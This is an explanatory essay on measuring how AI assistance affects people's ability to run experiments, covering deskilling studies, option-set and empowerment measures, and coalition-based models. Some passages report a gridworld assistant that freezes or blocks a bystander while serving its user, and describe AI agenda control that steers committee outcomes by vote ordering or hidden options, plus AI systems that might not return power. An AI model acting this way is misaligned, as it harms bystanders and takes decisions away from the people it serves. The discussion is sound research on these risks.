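# Measuring whether AI assistance expands or erodes people's ability to experiment

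## What the ability to experiment is, and what a measure of it must separate

An experiment, in the everyday sense, is a trial whose outcome nobody knows beforehand and that somebody hopes to learn from. Scientists run experiments, but so do restaurants that change their menu, councils that reroute a bus, and couples who rent a cottage for a winter before selling their flat. Many people now plan and judge such trials with an AI assistant, a program that answers questions in ordinary language and can carry out some tasks by itself. This help may make trials easier to run and better, so that people attempt more of them. Or people may hand over so much of the work that they can no longer design a trial, judge it or stick with it on their own.

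A workable definition of the ability to experiment is the real opportunity and skill to choose a question, try something, bear the consequences of failure, interpret the result and change course. AI can affect either the opportunity or the skill without affecting the other.

### The steps of an experiment

In a hypothetical example with invented figures, a woman who owns a small hardware shop is thinking of selling houseplants. She has an AI adviser on her phone. Her experiment has six steps.

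1. Choosing the question. Does the shop stock too few kinds of thing, or do too few people walk in? Houseplants make sense mainly if the range is the problem. If the adviser brought up houseplants and she nodded, she skipped this step, however well the rest goes.
2. Thinking of options. Cacti, herbs, cut flowers, or no plants at all and a bench for repairing bicycles. The adviser can list forty of these in seconds.
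3. Setting up a test. One shelf, thirty plants, eight weeks, and a record of what that shelf earned before. If she starts in April she also needs last April's takings, because half the shop sells better in spring.
4. Affording failure. Unsold plants die. The adviser can help her shrink the trial, but it cannot cover the rent.
5. Reading the result. The plants took £900. The paint that used to stand on that shelf took £700 in the same weeks last year, and paint doesn't wilt. Is that a success?
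6. Changing course. She drops the plants, or doubles the order, or moves them to the window and tries again. This takes some nerve if she has already told all her customers about it.

A person could get much better at listing options and much worse at interpreting results in the same year, and a single overall score would hide both changes.

### Why people have valued it

In *On Liberty* (1859), the philosopher John Stuart Mill wanted society to leave room for "different experiments of living", partly because other people learn from them. He conceded that few people's experiments would improve on established practice if others copied them, but thought that without those few people "human life would become a stagnant pool".

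Mill's other reason is that people develop their abilities by making their own choices. Someone who picks her own plan of life needs observation, foresight, the energy to gather materials for a decision, discrimination to decide, and the firmness to hold to her decision. This list is close to the shopkeeper's. Mill wrote that these powers are "improved only by being used". Cash, Kelly and colleagues (2026) make a similar point in the terms of modern psychology: people need practice to acquire a skill and continued practice to keep it from decaying.

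Mill's criticism of custom applies to an AI adviser with little change. He granted that custom is evidence of what other people's experience has taught them. But their experience may be too narrow, they may have misread it, or the lesson may be correct but not suit this particular person. Even where custom is right, a person who follows it only because it is custom gets no practice in judging. Similarly, a shopkeeper who stocks whatever the AI recommends may do well and still get no practice in judging what to stock.

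Once a machine can do some of the work, a trial can serve one of the two reasons without serving the other. If all that matters is that society finds out whether hardware shops can sell plants, it doesn't matter who designed the trial. *On Robert Owen and the History of Experiments in Living* (Schliesser, 2024) describes roughly this division among modern readers of Mill. Elizabeth Anderson treats an experiment in living as a test of one's own idea of a good life, with Mill's upbringing and later breakdown as the model case. Ryan Muldoon treats such experiments as a collective means of discovery over long periods. A researcher who follows Anderson would study individuals, while one who follows Muldoon would study the spread of trials across a population.

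### What people can do and what they do

Mill asked that nobody stop a person from trying things at her own risk, but that freedom is worth little to someone who lacks the means to try them. The economist and philosopher Amartya Sen developed terms for describing this gap. A capability is what a person is really able to do or be, whether or not she chooses it, and a functioning is what she actually does or is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Capability Approach* (2011) cites Sen's example of fasting and starving, in which both people go without food but the one who fasts could eat.

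Whether a person can turn a resource into a capability depends on what Sen calls conversion factors. A bicycle, the usual example, gives mobility to someone who has learned to ride (a personal factor), in a society that lets women cycle (a social one), where there are decent roads (an environmental one). An AI adviser is a resource in the same sense. To use it to run a trial of houseplants, the shopkeeper has to read well enough to notice a vague answer, hold a lease that lets her sell plants, and have a wholesaler within driving distance. *HEARSAYBENCH* (2026), a set of test scenarios for AI models, applies this idea. Each scenario sets a person's conversion factors and tests whether the model recognises them and gives advice that this person could act on.

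A count of trials therefore measures only functioning. Three shopkeepers who tried nothing new last year would all score zero, even if their reasons differed. One likes her shop as it is. Another had a plan but would have lost her lease after one bad month. The third didn't realise that a trial could be so small. A franchisee who ran five trials because head office ordered them would score far higher than all three, although she chose none of the questions.

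Capability can also grow while the number of trials stays the same. Suppose a shopkeeper can afford to lose £1,500, and a trial requires £1,000 of stock and a retail consultant who charges £800. The total of £1,800 is more than she can risk. With an AI adviser at £20 a month for two months, the total falls to £1,040, and she can run the trial. If she then decides not to change the shop, business statistics won't show that she gained the ability to try.

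Faster exploration further complicates the count. Hedoin's *AI and Individuality* quotes the philosopher Carlo Cordasco, who found that with AI he could reach a provisional verdict on an argument in an afternoon instead of a fortnight, and so dropped bad questions sooner. The number of ideas he tested would rise sharply, while the number of papers he finished might stay the same or fall.

Researchers keep counting functionings because, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, they are almost always easier to observe than capabilities. Sen's partial remedy was to record both what people do and the alternatives they had. *CARE* (2026), a framework for assessing reproductive-health technology, contains a similar rule for tools, which is to assess them by what users can do and be rather than by usage statistics.

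### Before, with and without

For skill, a measure must instead separate assisted ability from unaided ability. Let U0 be how well the shopkeeper runs a trial before she has the adviser. A year later, A1 is how well she does with the adviser (her assisted ability), and U1 is how well she does at the same date with the adviser taken away (her unaided ability). Suppose experienced retailers score her out of 100, on a fresh problem each time.

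| Outcome after a year | U0 | A1 | U1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both up | 50 | 70 | 58 |
| Split | 50 | 70 | 40 |
| Both down | 50 | 45 | 40 |

If both scores rise, she has picked something up from the adviser; perhaps it kept asking about last April until she learned to ask for herself. If both fall, she follows poor advice and has grown rusty as well. (An adviser that made her write her own plan first might even slow her down today and leave her better alone, with A1 below U0 and U1 above it.)

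In the split case, whether AI expands or erodes her ability has no single answer. On the same afternoon, her assisted score is 20 points above where she started and her unaided score is 10 points below, so a headline that reports only one score will mislead.

The first of two easy mistakes with this scheme is to treat the drop from A1 to U1 as erosion. Any useful tool produces such a drop, and in the "both up" row it is 12 points. *Autonomy by Design* (Buijsman, Carter and Bermúdez, 2025) describes students who gave worse feedback on their classmates' work after researchers removed an AI aid than they had with it. That comparison doesn't show whether the students fell below their starting point, and Buijsman and his co-authors accept that the decline may not be deskilling, the loss of skill through handing tasks to a machine.

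The other mistake is to forget that people learn without AI too. The shopkeeper would have learned something just from running her shop for a year. If she would have reached 62 without any adviser, then a U1 of 58 is a shortfall, even though it improves on her earlier score. Only a comparison group without AI can reveal that shortfall, which is why trials that remove the assistant, such as *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026) and the one by Liu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Borrowed or kept?*, matter so much here.

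Real data rarely fill in the whole table. In the best-known field case, on colonoscopy, Budzyń and colleagues reported in 2025 that experienced doctors found adenomas (growths that can become cancer) in 28.4% of unaided procedures before their clinics introduced AI and in 22.4% of unaided procedures afterwards. These look like U0 and U1, with a fall of about a fifth, but *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) collects serious objections. The patients before and after differed in ways that affect detection, there were only nineteen doctors, and the number of adenomas per procedure did not significantly decline, which is odd if the doctors had lost skill. An earlier randomised trial had found no detection benefit from this class of AI. So A1 may have been no higher than U0. If so, the doctors either lost skill while gaining nothing from the AI or lost no skill, and the data can't show which.

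### Whether a lost skill matters while the tool is there

Many writers think the shopkeeper need not mind the split case. Buijsman and colleagues argue that it may be unproblematic for a coder to become worse at coding alone after long use of AI coding assistants, if coder and assistant together now do better than the coder once did alone. carlolc argues in *No, AI won't deskill students* that people lost the ability to do long division after they stopped needing it, and so lost nothing they still had a use for. Cosmos Institute's *On the Noble Uses of AI* gives the example of mathematicians, who are worse at mental arithmetic than their predecessors but better at mathematics.

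The shopkeeper's average score supports this side even if the adviser is often unavailable. If she has the adviser for a share p of her trials, her average is 70p + 40(1 − p), which exceeds her old 50 whenever p is above one third. If the adviser broke down half the time, she would still average 55. An argument that she has lost out therefore has to identify something this average omits.

One thing it omits is the timing of withdrawal. Outages and bankruptcies aren't spread evenly over a career, and they hit every customer of the same supplier at once. A shop that fails in a bad month can't offset that month with good ones. *The fundamental skills approach to deskilling* (2026) includes an extreme version of this argument, the case of an electromagnetic pulse.

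A drop in her own score can also raise the price she pays for the adviser. When she can score 50 alone, the adviser is worth 20 points to her. Once her own score has dropped to 40, it is worth 30, so a seller can charge more for the same product. Competition between sellers may well prevent that, but she would then depend on that competition.

The hardest objection to answer on the tool's behalf is that the adviser is sometimes wrong, though how much this matters depends on how often it happens. Suppose her A1 of 70 is an average. In nine trials out of ten the adviser is right and she scores 75; in the tenth it is wrong, she doesn't notice, and she scores 25. Had she kept her old skill and caught the mistake, she would have fallen back on her own 50 and averaged 72.5, which is only slightly higher. If the adviser is wrong half the time, she averages 50 with it, where her old skill would have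 brought her 62.5. That is still better than the 40 she now scores alone, but no better than the 50 she scored before she had the adviser.

Buijsman and colleagues explain that AI systems are hard to check because they mostly come without warning signs, whereas a damaged shovel looks damaged and radiologists train to recognise the ways a scan goes wrong. AI systems also become less reliable on inputs unlike their training data. An experiment is by definition an attempt at something whose payoff is unknown, so experimenters are probably more exposed to this problem than people doing routine work. *Autonomous artificial intelligence, scientific research, and human values* raises the worry that scientists who let AI design their experiments and analyse their data may lose the skills they need to evaluate either.

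The two camps disagree less than they seem to, because hardly anyone defends the loss of every skill. Buijsman and his co-authors consider losing autonomy in decision-making much more problematic than losing skill in coding or mental arithmetic. Ferdman (2025), in *AI deskilling is a structural problem*, likewise accepts that losing the skill of coding or basket-weaving may be harmless, but not that losing the core capacities to know, create, form relationships and use one's will is. *The extended hollowed mind* argues that the comparison between AI and calculators holds for procedures and retrieval but is misleading for reasoning that combines many things.

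Experimenting involves both kinds of skill. The shopkeeper can safely forget how to work out an average week's takings, but she still needs to be able to choose the question, read the result and decide when to stop, because she would use those skills to notice that the adviser had led her astray. Thinking of options falls somewhere between. Cosmos Institute's *Is algorithmic mediation always bad for autonomy?* warns that people who only select from ready-made answers get less practice in deliberating, even though they still make the choice. A useful measure of U1 would therefore score the steps separately.

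A defender of the tool can still reply that better advisers will one day check their own advice and never go offline. Most of the practical objections would then no longer apply, but Mill's still would. He imagined automatons that could build houses, grow corn and try legal cases, and thought that exchanging even imperfect people for them would be a considerable loss. Whether he was right depends on what is worth having, which test scores can't determine.

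### Persons, firms and societies

Suppose a chain of fifty shops buys the hardware shop. Head office uses AI to test forty new product lines a year, where the local managers used to try ten between them. The firm has become better at experimenting, but its managers, who now stock what head office tells them to, have become worse. This arrangement is older than AI. Robert Owen ran the mill village of New Lanark in the early nineteenth century and presented it as an experiment, one that Schliesser stresses was paternalistic. Owen chose the question and interpreted the result of an experiment on villagers he housed, schooled and drilled.

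Firms can also suffer, even if each employee produces more with AI, when nobody is left who can judge the output or train a successor. Janet Rafner, a management researcher at Aarhus University, told Communications of the ACM that unchecked deskilling can erode both individual expertise and "the capacity of organizations".

AI assistance can also lead more people to experiment while society as a whole tries fewer different things. Suppose 20 of a region's 100 shopkeepers used to try a new product each year, testing 15 different products between them. With AI advisers, 60 shopkeepers try one, but the advisers give similar answers, so the shops test only 5 different products. The region learns about 5 products instead of 15, though it learns about those 5 more reliably. On Mill's argument from social learning, the region could easily be worse off.

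An average can also hide the difference between people who gain from AI and people who decline. Hedoin expects a "cognitive aristocracy", a minority who gain a great deal while others decline. If 10 shopkeepers gain 30 points of unaided ability and another 90 lose 2 each, the mean rises by 1.2 points even though most of them got worse. The damage may also appear late. Kotsko, in *Spare Capacity*, argues that if schools had let children use calculators without limit, the lost skill would have become harder to recover once those children became the mathematics teachers.

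Finally, some experiments can only be run by a group. Shopkeepers who want to close their street to cars for a summer need a decisive coalition, a group whose agreement is enough to decide the matter. An adviser may make every shopkeeper better at planning the trial and interpreting the sales figures afterwards, but they still can't run it if two landlords have a veto and use it.

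## Formal measures of freedom and influence

Counting trials doesn't distinguish a shopkeeper who doesn't want to sell houseplants from one whose lease forbids it. That requires measuring what each could have done. Economists have tried to do this by ranking sets of options. Information theorists calculate how much a person's actions determine what happens next, and voting theorists list the groups that can settle a decision. All three methods give exact answers for small invented cases, which also make it easy to see what each measure omits.

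### Counting options

In economics, a person's opportunity set contains the things she could choose and would get if she chose them. In *On Ranking Opportunity Sets in Terms of Freedom of Choice*, Pattanaik and Xu (1990) asked when one set offers more freedom than another. They started from three axioms that seem hard to reject.

1. All sets with a single option offer the same freedom. A shopkeeper who can only sell cacti is as unfree as one who can only sell herbs.
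2. Two options offer more freedom than either of them alone.
3. Adding the same new option to two sets, or removing it from both, leaves their ranking as it was.

Together, these axioms imply that set A offers at least as much freedom as set B exactly when A contains at least as many options as B.

The sets {cacti, herbs} and {cut flowers, repair bench} show why. By the first axiom, cacti alone offer the same freedom as cut flowers alone. By the third axiom, adding herbs to both preserves the equality, so {cacti, herbs} offers the same freedom as {cut flowers, herbs}. Herbs alone also offer the same freedom as a repair bench alone, so adding cut flowers to both gives {cut flowers, herbs} the same freedom as {cut flowers, repair bench}. The two original sets therefore offer equal freedom. Swapping one option at a time gives the same result for any two sets of equal size, and by the second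 and third axioms, larger sets offer more freedom than smaller ones.

Pattanaik and Xu called this principle "naive", mostly because of a problem with the third axiom, which doesn't account for how similar the options are. Suppose one shopkeeper can sell only green watering cans and another only cacti, so they are equally unfree. If both are then allowed to sell blue watering cans too, the first gains a choice of colour and the second a choice of business, but the axiom still ranks them as equally free.

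The second axiom has critics too. The philosopher Johan Gustafsson, in *A Paradox for the Intrinsic Value of Freedom of Choice*, argues that freedom of choice gains no intrinsic value from an extra option that every rational person would rank below those already there. A watering can with a hole in it would be such an option. His claim concerns the value of freedom and the axiom concerns its amount, so one could accept both. But the claim is a problem for anyone who counts options because freedom is valuable, since the leaky can would raise the count without adding intrinsic value.

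An obvious fix is to group similar options and count the groups. That solves the problem of the watering cans, but it treats any two options as either similar or not, even though cacti are closer to herbs than to a bicycle repair bench. In *Freedom of choice*, Klemisch-Ahlert (1993) considered the range of the options instead. On this view, only the distance between the extremes matters, so another option between them adds nothing.

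Ecologists measure species diversity with a formula that accounts for how similar the species are, and the same formula can be applied to a person's options. Each pair of options is given a similarity between 0 (nothing in common) and 1 (identical), and s is the average over all pairs, including each option paired with itself. The effective number of options is 1/s. If an AI adviser suggests twenty houseplants and any two of them are 0.9 similar, s is 0.905 and the effective number is about 1.1. If another adviser suggests only four things to try, but any two are 0.1 similar, s is 0.325 and the effective number is about 3.1. The second adviser therefore offers more options by this measure, although a plain count would rank the first higher.

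However, this formula can oddly give a lower score when an option is added. Two options with nothing in common score 2, but adding an exact copy of one lowers the score to 1.8, though the shopkeeper has lost nothing. Such problems are common. In *Freedom of choice and diversity of options*, Van Hees (2004) examined several ways of making a freedom ranking sensitive to diversity and proved that, for each, the conditions he wanted the ranking to meet could not all hold at once. He also found that a great deal depends on how one measures the distance between options. A similarity score of 0.9 for two houseplants, for example, can be disputed, because a cactus survives a fortnight without water and a fern doesn't, and that may be the difference a busy shopkeeper cares about.

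No existing ranking is both sensitive to diversity and free of awkward results. Still, for the adviser with twenty similar suggestions, the length of the list is fairly clearly a bad measure of the freedom it adds, and any reasonable allowance for similarity makes the effective number of suggestions much smaller than twenty. A researcher who reports an effective number should also report the similarity scores used to calculate it, so that readers can try different scores.

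The axioms also don't address the difference between a suggestion and an option. If the shopkeeper can't afford a repair bench, suggesting one doesn't add it to her opportunity set. If she could have sold cacti all along, the adviser has made her aware of an option she already had. This may be worth a lot, but it doesn't change the size of her opportunity set.

### Influence in bits

An option in an opportunity set is something a person gets for certain if she chooses it. Experiments rarely offer that. In 2005 the computer scientists Alexander Klyubin, Daniel Polani and Chrystopher Nehaniv proposed a measure that allows for uncertainty, which they called empowerment: the most information that a person's actions can carry about the later state of the world. Du, Tiomkin and colleagues (2020), in *AvE*, write the quantity inside it as

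I(A; S′ | s) = H(S′ | s) − H(S′ | A, s),

where s is the present state, A the person's actions and S′ the state some steps later. H is entropy, the standard measure of uncertainty: H = −Σ p log₂ p over the possible outcomes, so a fair coin has 1 bit and four equally likely outcomes have 2. The first term is how uncertain the later state is before anyone knows what she did. The second is how uncertain it remains once her actions are known. Their difference, the mutual information, is the part of the variation that depends on her. Empowerment is the largest value this difference can take over all the ways she might act.

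Suppose the shopkeeper's adviser orders stock for her. She can tell it to fill a shelf with plants, herbs, tools or paint, and it does exactly as she asks. If she gives the four instructions equally often, the shelf's later state has 2 bits of entropy, which falls to 0 once her instruction is known. Her empowerment is 2 − 0 = 2 bits. No other way of choosing instructions would give more, because four outcomes can have at most 2 bits of entropy.

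Now suppose the adviser always fills the shelf with paint because paint sells. The later state has no entropy, so her empowerment is 0 − 0 = 0. Her empowerment is also 0 if the adviser ignores her and picks one of the four at random, even though the shelf then varies as much as before (2 bits). Knowing her request removes none of that uncertainty, so the calculation is 2 − 2 = 0.

Partial reliability reduces empowerment more than one might expect. If the adviser carries out her instruction 70% of the time and otherwise picks one of the other three options with equal probability, her empowerment falls from 2 bits to about 0.64.

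Empowerment measures capability, or what a person could bring about, because it is defined as the largest possible mutual information. Many recent papers instead measure *effective* empowerment, the mutual information under the person's actual behaviour, because researchers can observe how people act but not all the ways they might have acted. On this measure, a shopkeeper who has four shelves to choose from but always picks paint, because she likes selling it, scores 0, the same as one who has no choice. Effective empowerment therefore misses the difference between fasting and starving, which Sen's distinction was meant to capture.

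Even in its full form, empowerment does not measure whether a person's influence is over anything that matters. Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig (2026) point out in *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* that, when outcomes are certain, empowerment is just log₂ of the number of courses of events that an observer could tell apart. It is again a count of options, including near-duplicates. In their example, a person has four possible goals and three steps in which to reach one. An assistant can either let her work towards the goals or block them all and give her a board of seven switches. With the board, she can flip one switch or none at each step, which allows 8 × 8 × 8 = 512 sequences, or 9 bits. With the goals available, there are only 13 sequences (reaching one of the four goals at one of the three steps, or reaching none),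 or about 3.7 bits. An assistant that maximised her empowerment would therefore give her the switches, and she could not reach any of her goals.

Mutual information also doesn't measure whether people get what they ask for. If an adviser always gave someone herbs when she asked for plants and plants when she asked for herbs, the score would stay the same, because different requests would still lead to different results. She could learn the swap and work around it, but until then she would get the wrong thing every time.

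Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, respond by putting goals into the formula. For each goal g that a person might have, let C(g) be her chance of reaching it if she tried, discounted for delay. Her power is then

log₂ Σ C(g)^ζ,

where the exponent ζ is greater than 1 so that reliable chances count for more than uncertain ones. Someone who can choose among k goals and reach any of them for certain has log₂ k bits, so the four obedient shelves still give 2. With ζ = 2, the value they favour, two certain goals give 1 bit while four goals at even odds give 0. On the switchboard every chance is zero, which puts her at the bottom of the scale.

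This version is more promising for studying experimentation. It draws on Sen's capability approach, and because it uses a model of how people actually behave, a person's mistakes can lower their score. But someone has to write down the list of goals, and people often start an experiment without knowing what they want from it. Ruiz-Serra and his co-authors note that their results don't extend to goals outside the list.

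### Assistants trained to raise it

Empowerment appeals to people who build assistants because an assistant can raise it without guessing what the user wants. Du, Tiomkin and colleagues approximated empowerment as the variety of end states that a simulated person reaches by moving at random, and trained simple assistants to increase it. Myers, Ellis and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards*, replaced this approximation with learned estimates of effective empowerment. They tested their assistant with simulated players, not real people, in *Overcooked*, a game in which two players share a kitchen. In a cramped kitchen, a simulated cook scored about 91 with their assistant, 69 with an assistant that moved at random, and 5 with the older method.

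Ellis, Myers and colleagues (2025) then tried the idea on programmers in *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*. They reasoned that a person has little influence over the future while typing something predictable. They use an AI model to estimate how predictable each stretch of a program is, and train the assistant to write the predictable stretch and stop where the next step becomes hard to guess, so that the human can take over.

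On 554 competition problems, with another AI model standing in for the programmer, this training raised the success rate by an average of 192% over conventional training. In a separate study, 18 people tried the new assistant and an ordinary one without knowing which was which, and 78% said they preferred the new one. They accepted 8.1% of its suggestions, compared with 6.2% for the other, and deleted less of what they had accepted. The new assistant made fewer suggestions (about 208 per person, compared with 333), and they were half as long.

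That result is encouraging for the people who must read the suggestions, but it is weak evidence about empowerment. The training rule caps how unpredictable the assistant's text may be. That unpredictability is only an upper bound on the mutual information between what the person would have typed and what comes later. People may also have preferred the assistant partly because its suggestions were shorter, and a preference after fifteen minutes with each assistant doesn't show whether anyone could do more afterwards. Still, an assistant that does the routine part and stops at the decisions would keep a shopkeeper in practice at choosing and judging, the skills she most needs to keep.

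People don't always want more empowerment. Myers and colleagues give the example of a family that decides to have a child. The parents will have far fewer holidays to choose from, and an assistant that protected their options would try to talk them out of it. Many serious experiments in living also reduce people's options, because they can't try out a marriage or a move abroad while keeping all their other options.

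Computing the exact figure for such a life is infeasible. If the shopkeeper makes ten yes-or-no decisions a week during an eight-week trial, she has 2⁸⁰ possible courses of action, or about 1.2 × 10²⁴. The formula requires the probability of every later state under each of them. Somebody must also choose how far ahead to look and which differences between states count, and the result depends on both choices.

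A deeper problem is that she runs the trial because nobody knows those probabilities, while empowerment depends on what her actions would in fact lead to, not on what she knows. A person facing four unmarked doors has 2 bits of empowerment even if she can't guess what is behind any of them. The purpose of an experiment is to learn what is behind the doors, but learning it adds nothing to her score.

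For assistants already in use, Ruiz-Serra and colleagues offer a more modest measure, which uses logs to compare how often people reach the goal they were pursuing with how often they would reach it by chance. If there are four equally likely goals and one comes about each time, a success rate of 70% against a chance rate of 25% means that outcomes carry at least 0.64 bits of information about what people were pursuing. The success rate must be reported with the bits, because an assistant that never delivered the right goal would also score above zero, at 0.42 bits. The measure also requires someone to label what each user was trying to do.

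### From one person's influence to everyone's

An assistant can add to its user's influence by taking some from other people. In *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025) placed a simulated user, a bystander and an assistant on a five-by-five grid with walls and movable boxes. They trained the assistant to raise the user's effective empowerment, looking three steps ahead. The bystander had less influence than with an assistant that acted at random in 27% to 56% of randomly generated layouts, depending on what the trained assistant could do. When the assistant instead guessed the user's goal and worked towards it, the range was 49% to 96%. The 96% came from a version that could freeze the bystander for three steps, and did so whenever the bystander came near the user.

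One assistant pushed boxes towards the bystander's goal and then stayed on the goal itself. Nothing in its training discouraged this. When the researchers had the assistant maximise the sum of both people's empowerment, the bystander gained in about half of the layouts where the original assistant had done harm, but the user got less done. These are tiny worlds with programmed inhabitants, so the results don't measure how often real assistants harm bystanders. But they do show that one can't determine a group's influence by measuring each user's gain.

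Researchers must choose how to add up influence across people. Heitzig and Potham's formula gives the most weight to the people with the least influence. In its simplest setting, a group's power is −log₂ Σ 2^(−I), where I is each person's power in bits. Two people with 2 bits each score 1. If one has 4 bits and the other 0, the total is the same but the score drops to about −0.09.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues, makes the best-known argument for watching the influence of whole populations. It argues that economies, states and cultures have served people's interests tolerably well partly because they couldn't run without people. Firms need workers and customers, governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers, and a culture needs people to carry it on. If AI does this work better or more cheaply, these institutions depend less on people,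 and people lose leverage. Firms and countries that hold back from using AI lose out to competitors. Changes in one sphere also speed up changes in the others, such as when companies that no longer need staff lobby a government that no longer needs their taxes on wages. On this account, people could permanently lose their influence even if no AI system seized power or misbehaved.

Critics can object that if AI systems do what their users want, people will use them to defend their interests, for instance by spotting a harmful law early and organising against it. This is a good objection to the claim that nobody would notice, but a weaker one to the argument about competition, because each assistant works for its own user and none is responsible for protecting people's collective influence.

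Another objection is that people can hand over work without handing over control. Shareholders don't run companies but can replace the managers, and pensioners can vote although they no longer work. Kulveit and colleagues can reply that courts and parliaments uphold those rights, and that their argument is about what happens to such institutions once they depend less on ordinary people. The main dispute is whether legal rights would survive that change. There is little historical evidence on this, because no state has yet been able to do without most of its population.

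Finally, a gradual process leaves time to correct course, but that time only helps if somebody can tell the process is under way. In its early stages, the process looks much like ordinary, harmless delegation, so a measure that could tell the two apart would be useful even if the bad outcome is unlikely.

### Counting coalitions

In April 2026, two researchers at RAND, an American policy research organisation, proposed three formal measures in *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency* (Moon and Boudreaux, 2026). The measures draw on social choice theory, the mathematics of how groups decide. The first is the distribution of decisive coalitions, or roughly which groups can settle matters. The other two are the size of the minimal decisive coalitions, which stop being decisive if any member leaves, and their composition, meaning how many members are human and how many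 are AI systems.

Suppose a butcher, a baker and a florist form their street's traders' committee and decide by majority. Any two of them can settle a matter, so there are three minimal decisive coalitions, all human. If the committee then gives votes to two AI systems, a majority becomes three out of five, and there are ten minimal decisive coalitions. Only one is all human, six contain two humans and one AI system, and three contain one human and both AI systems.

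| Committee | Minimal decisive coalitions | Members in each | All-human coalitions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three humans | 3 | 2 | 3 |
| Three humans and two AI voters | 10 | 3 | 1 |
| Two humans and one AI voter | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Three humans, with an AI system setting the agenda | 3 | 2 | 3 |

Before, any two traders could get what they wanted by agreeing, but now all three must agree if they lack AI support. The rise from three coalitions to ten therefore doesn't mean that the traders have more ways to get what they want. A report of the number of coalitions has to include who is in each one.

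Moon and Boudreaux describe three pathways by which AI reduces human agency. In disenfranchisement, fewer humans take part in decisions. In AI enfranchisement, AI systems gain decision-making power, as on the enlarged committee. The committee in the third row combines these two pathways, because an AI system has replaced the florist. In AI agenda control, AI systems shape which alternatives reach the humans who decide. In the model's formal end state, a single minimal coalition is decisive for every choice. Moon and Boudreaux treat a group's distance from that state as a warning of how close it is to a loss it can't reverse.

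An end state in which a single minimal decisive coalition settles everything is alarming if that coalition consists of AI systems, or if it includes an AI system whose consent is always necessary. Having a single such coalition doesn't by itself show that AI has disempowered people, because a committee of three humans who require unanimity also has only one, made up of all three members.

Voting rules also don't determine how members vote. In *Control of Collectivities and the Power of a Collectivity to Act*, the sociologist James Coleman (1968) made this point about his own analysis of the power that rules confer, which he considered a useful input to predictions of behaviour but not a basis for them. Suppose every voter on the enlarged committee is equally likely to vote yes or no. If all five vote independently, a trader's vote decides the outcome 37.5% of the time, down from 50% on the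 old committee. If the two AI voters are copies of the same model and always agree, the figure falls to 25%, even though all ten coalitions are the same. The AI voters then decide the outcome whenever the traders disagree, which happens 75% of the time.

Agenda control can leave the counts for the vote completely unchanged, as the last row of the table shows. Suppose the AI system has no vote and merely runs the meeting. The traders are choosing a trial for the summer: close the street to cars, hold a night market, or make parking free. Their preferences, from best to worst, are:

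- butcher: closed street, night market, free parking
- baker: night market, free parking, closed street
- florist: free parking, closed street, night market

Two of the three traders prefer the closed street to the night market, two prefer the night market to free parking, and two prefer free parking to the closed street, so the majority preferences form a cycle. If the AI system puts the closed street against the night market and then the winner against free parking, free parking wins. If it starts with the night market against free parking, the closed street enters last and wins. If the traders vote honestly, the last idea to enter always wins, so the AI system picks the outcome by choosing the order. Yet any two traders can still decide each vote, and every coalition consists only of humans.

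This trick needs a circular majority, and alert traders could vote tactically against it. A shortlist doesn't need a circular majority. If the traders have ten possible trials and the AI system shows them only two, the other eight can't win however the traders vote, unless somebody proposes one from the floor. In RAND's interview *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026), Boudreaux called agenda control the subtlest of the three mechanisms because people wouldn't know about the options the AI had excluded.

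A researcher could repair the count by treating the shortlist as part of the decision. No coalition of traders would then be decisive for the eight missing trials without the AI system. But to count this way, she would need to know what those eight trials were. She might ask the traders to write down their own ideas before they see the shortlist, then check how many appear on it. Boudreaux does something similar in his own work. He writes down his ideas before asking a model anything, because he worries that he will tend to accept whatever it gives him.

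He also said in that interview that AI has in many ways increased his agency, since he can now write apps and build simulations. This is consistent with the model, which concerns collective decisions. Every trader on the street could gain in the same way while their committee lost control of the street. Boudreaux expects such a loss to be hard to undo because the AI systems in control might not hand power back, people might no longer have the skills to take it, and removing the systems would be costly. Only the second reason concerns what people can do unaided, which coalition counts don't measure.

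### Which steps of an experiment the measures cover

The size of an opportunity set fits thinking of options better than it fits the shopkeeper's other five steps, especially after a correction for similarity. But it reflects only the options she could carry out, so a researcher would have to count separately the ideas that never occurred to her.

Empowerment partly measures whether someone can afford to fail, which the option count does not. If a shop owner's cheap trial fails and she can still choose among four ways to use the shelf, she has 2 bits of empowerment left. If an expensive trial fails and she has to close, she has 0. Empowerment calculated over a long enough horizon reflects that difference before she starts. It also falls when an adviser makes a decision hard to undo, so it captures the practical side of changing course, but not the nerve it takes.

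When a group runs the trial, coalition counts show who can start it and who can call it off. It is harder to measure who chooses the question. Agenda control comes closest, because the traders who vote on three summer trials may never have asked whether their street lacks visitors or just parking.

None of the three measures covers setting up a fair test or reading its result. The shopkeeper could have a hundred distinct options, ample savings and a decisive vote, and still conclude that plants sell well, forgetting that everything sells well in spring. Heitzig and Potham's formula can account for such errors, because C(g) is her chance of success given how she really behaves. One could calculate it with and without the adviser, but the formula doesn't provide those two chances, which have to be estimated by observing people as they try.

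## Surveys and interviews: asking people how much agency they have

The cheapest way to find out what people can do is to ask them. Development economists have done this for decades, mostly to learn how much agency women in poor countries have, meaning how far these women can set their own goals and act on them effectively. Anyone who surveys AI users will run into the same difficulties these economists did.

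### The questions

In *Agency and Empowerment*, Ibrahim and Alkire (2007) proposed a shortlist of questions that any household survey could include, so that researchers could compare countries. Where possible, they used questions that earlier surveys had tried out. The table gives shortened sample questions. Most come from *A Proposal for Internationally Comparable Indicators of Agency and Empowerment* (2012), the version that Alkire's research centre, the Oxford Poverty and Human Development Initiative (OPHI), prepared for interviewers.

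| Subject | Sample question |
|---|---|
| Personal decisions | How much control do you feel you have over everyday decisions? |
| Household decisions | Who usually decides on large purchases? If you wanted to, could you take part? |
| Motives in one area of life | Do you do this work because you enjoy it? Because others tell you to? |
| Changing one's own life | Which three things would you most like to change? Who will contribute most to any change? |
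| Changing things with others | How much say do you have in your group's decisions? |

The words "if you wanted to" make a survey question measure what people can do rather than what they actually do. A woman who leaves decisions about large purchases to her husband, but could take part in them, will answer differently from a woman whose husband won't let her.

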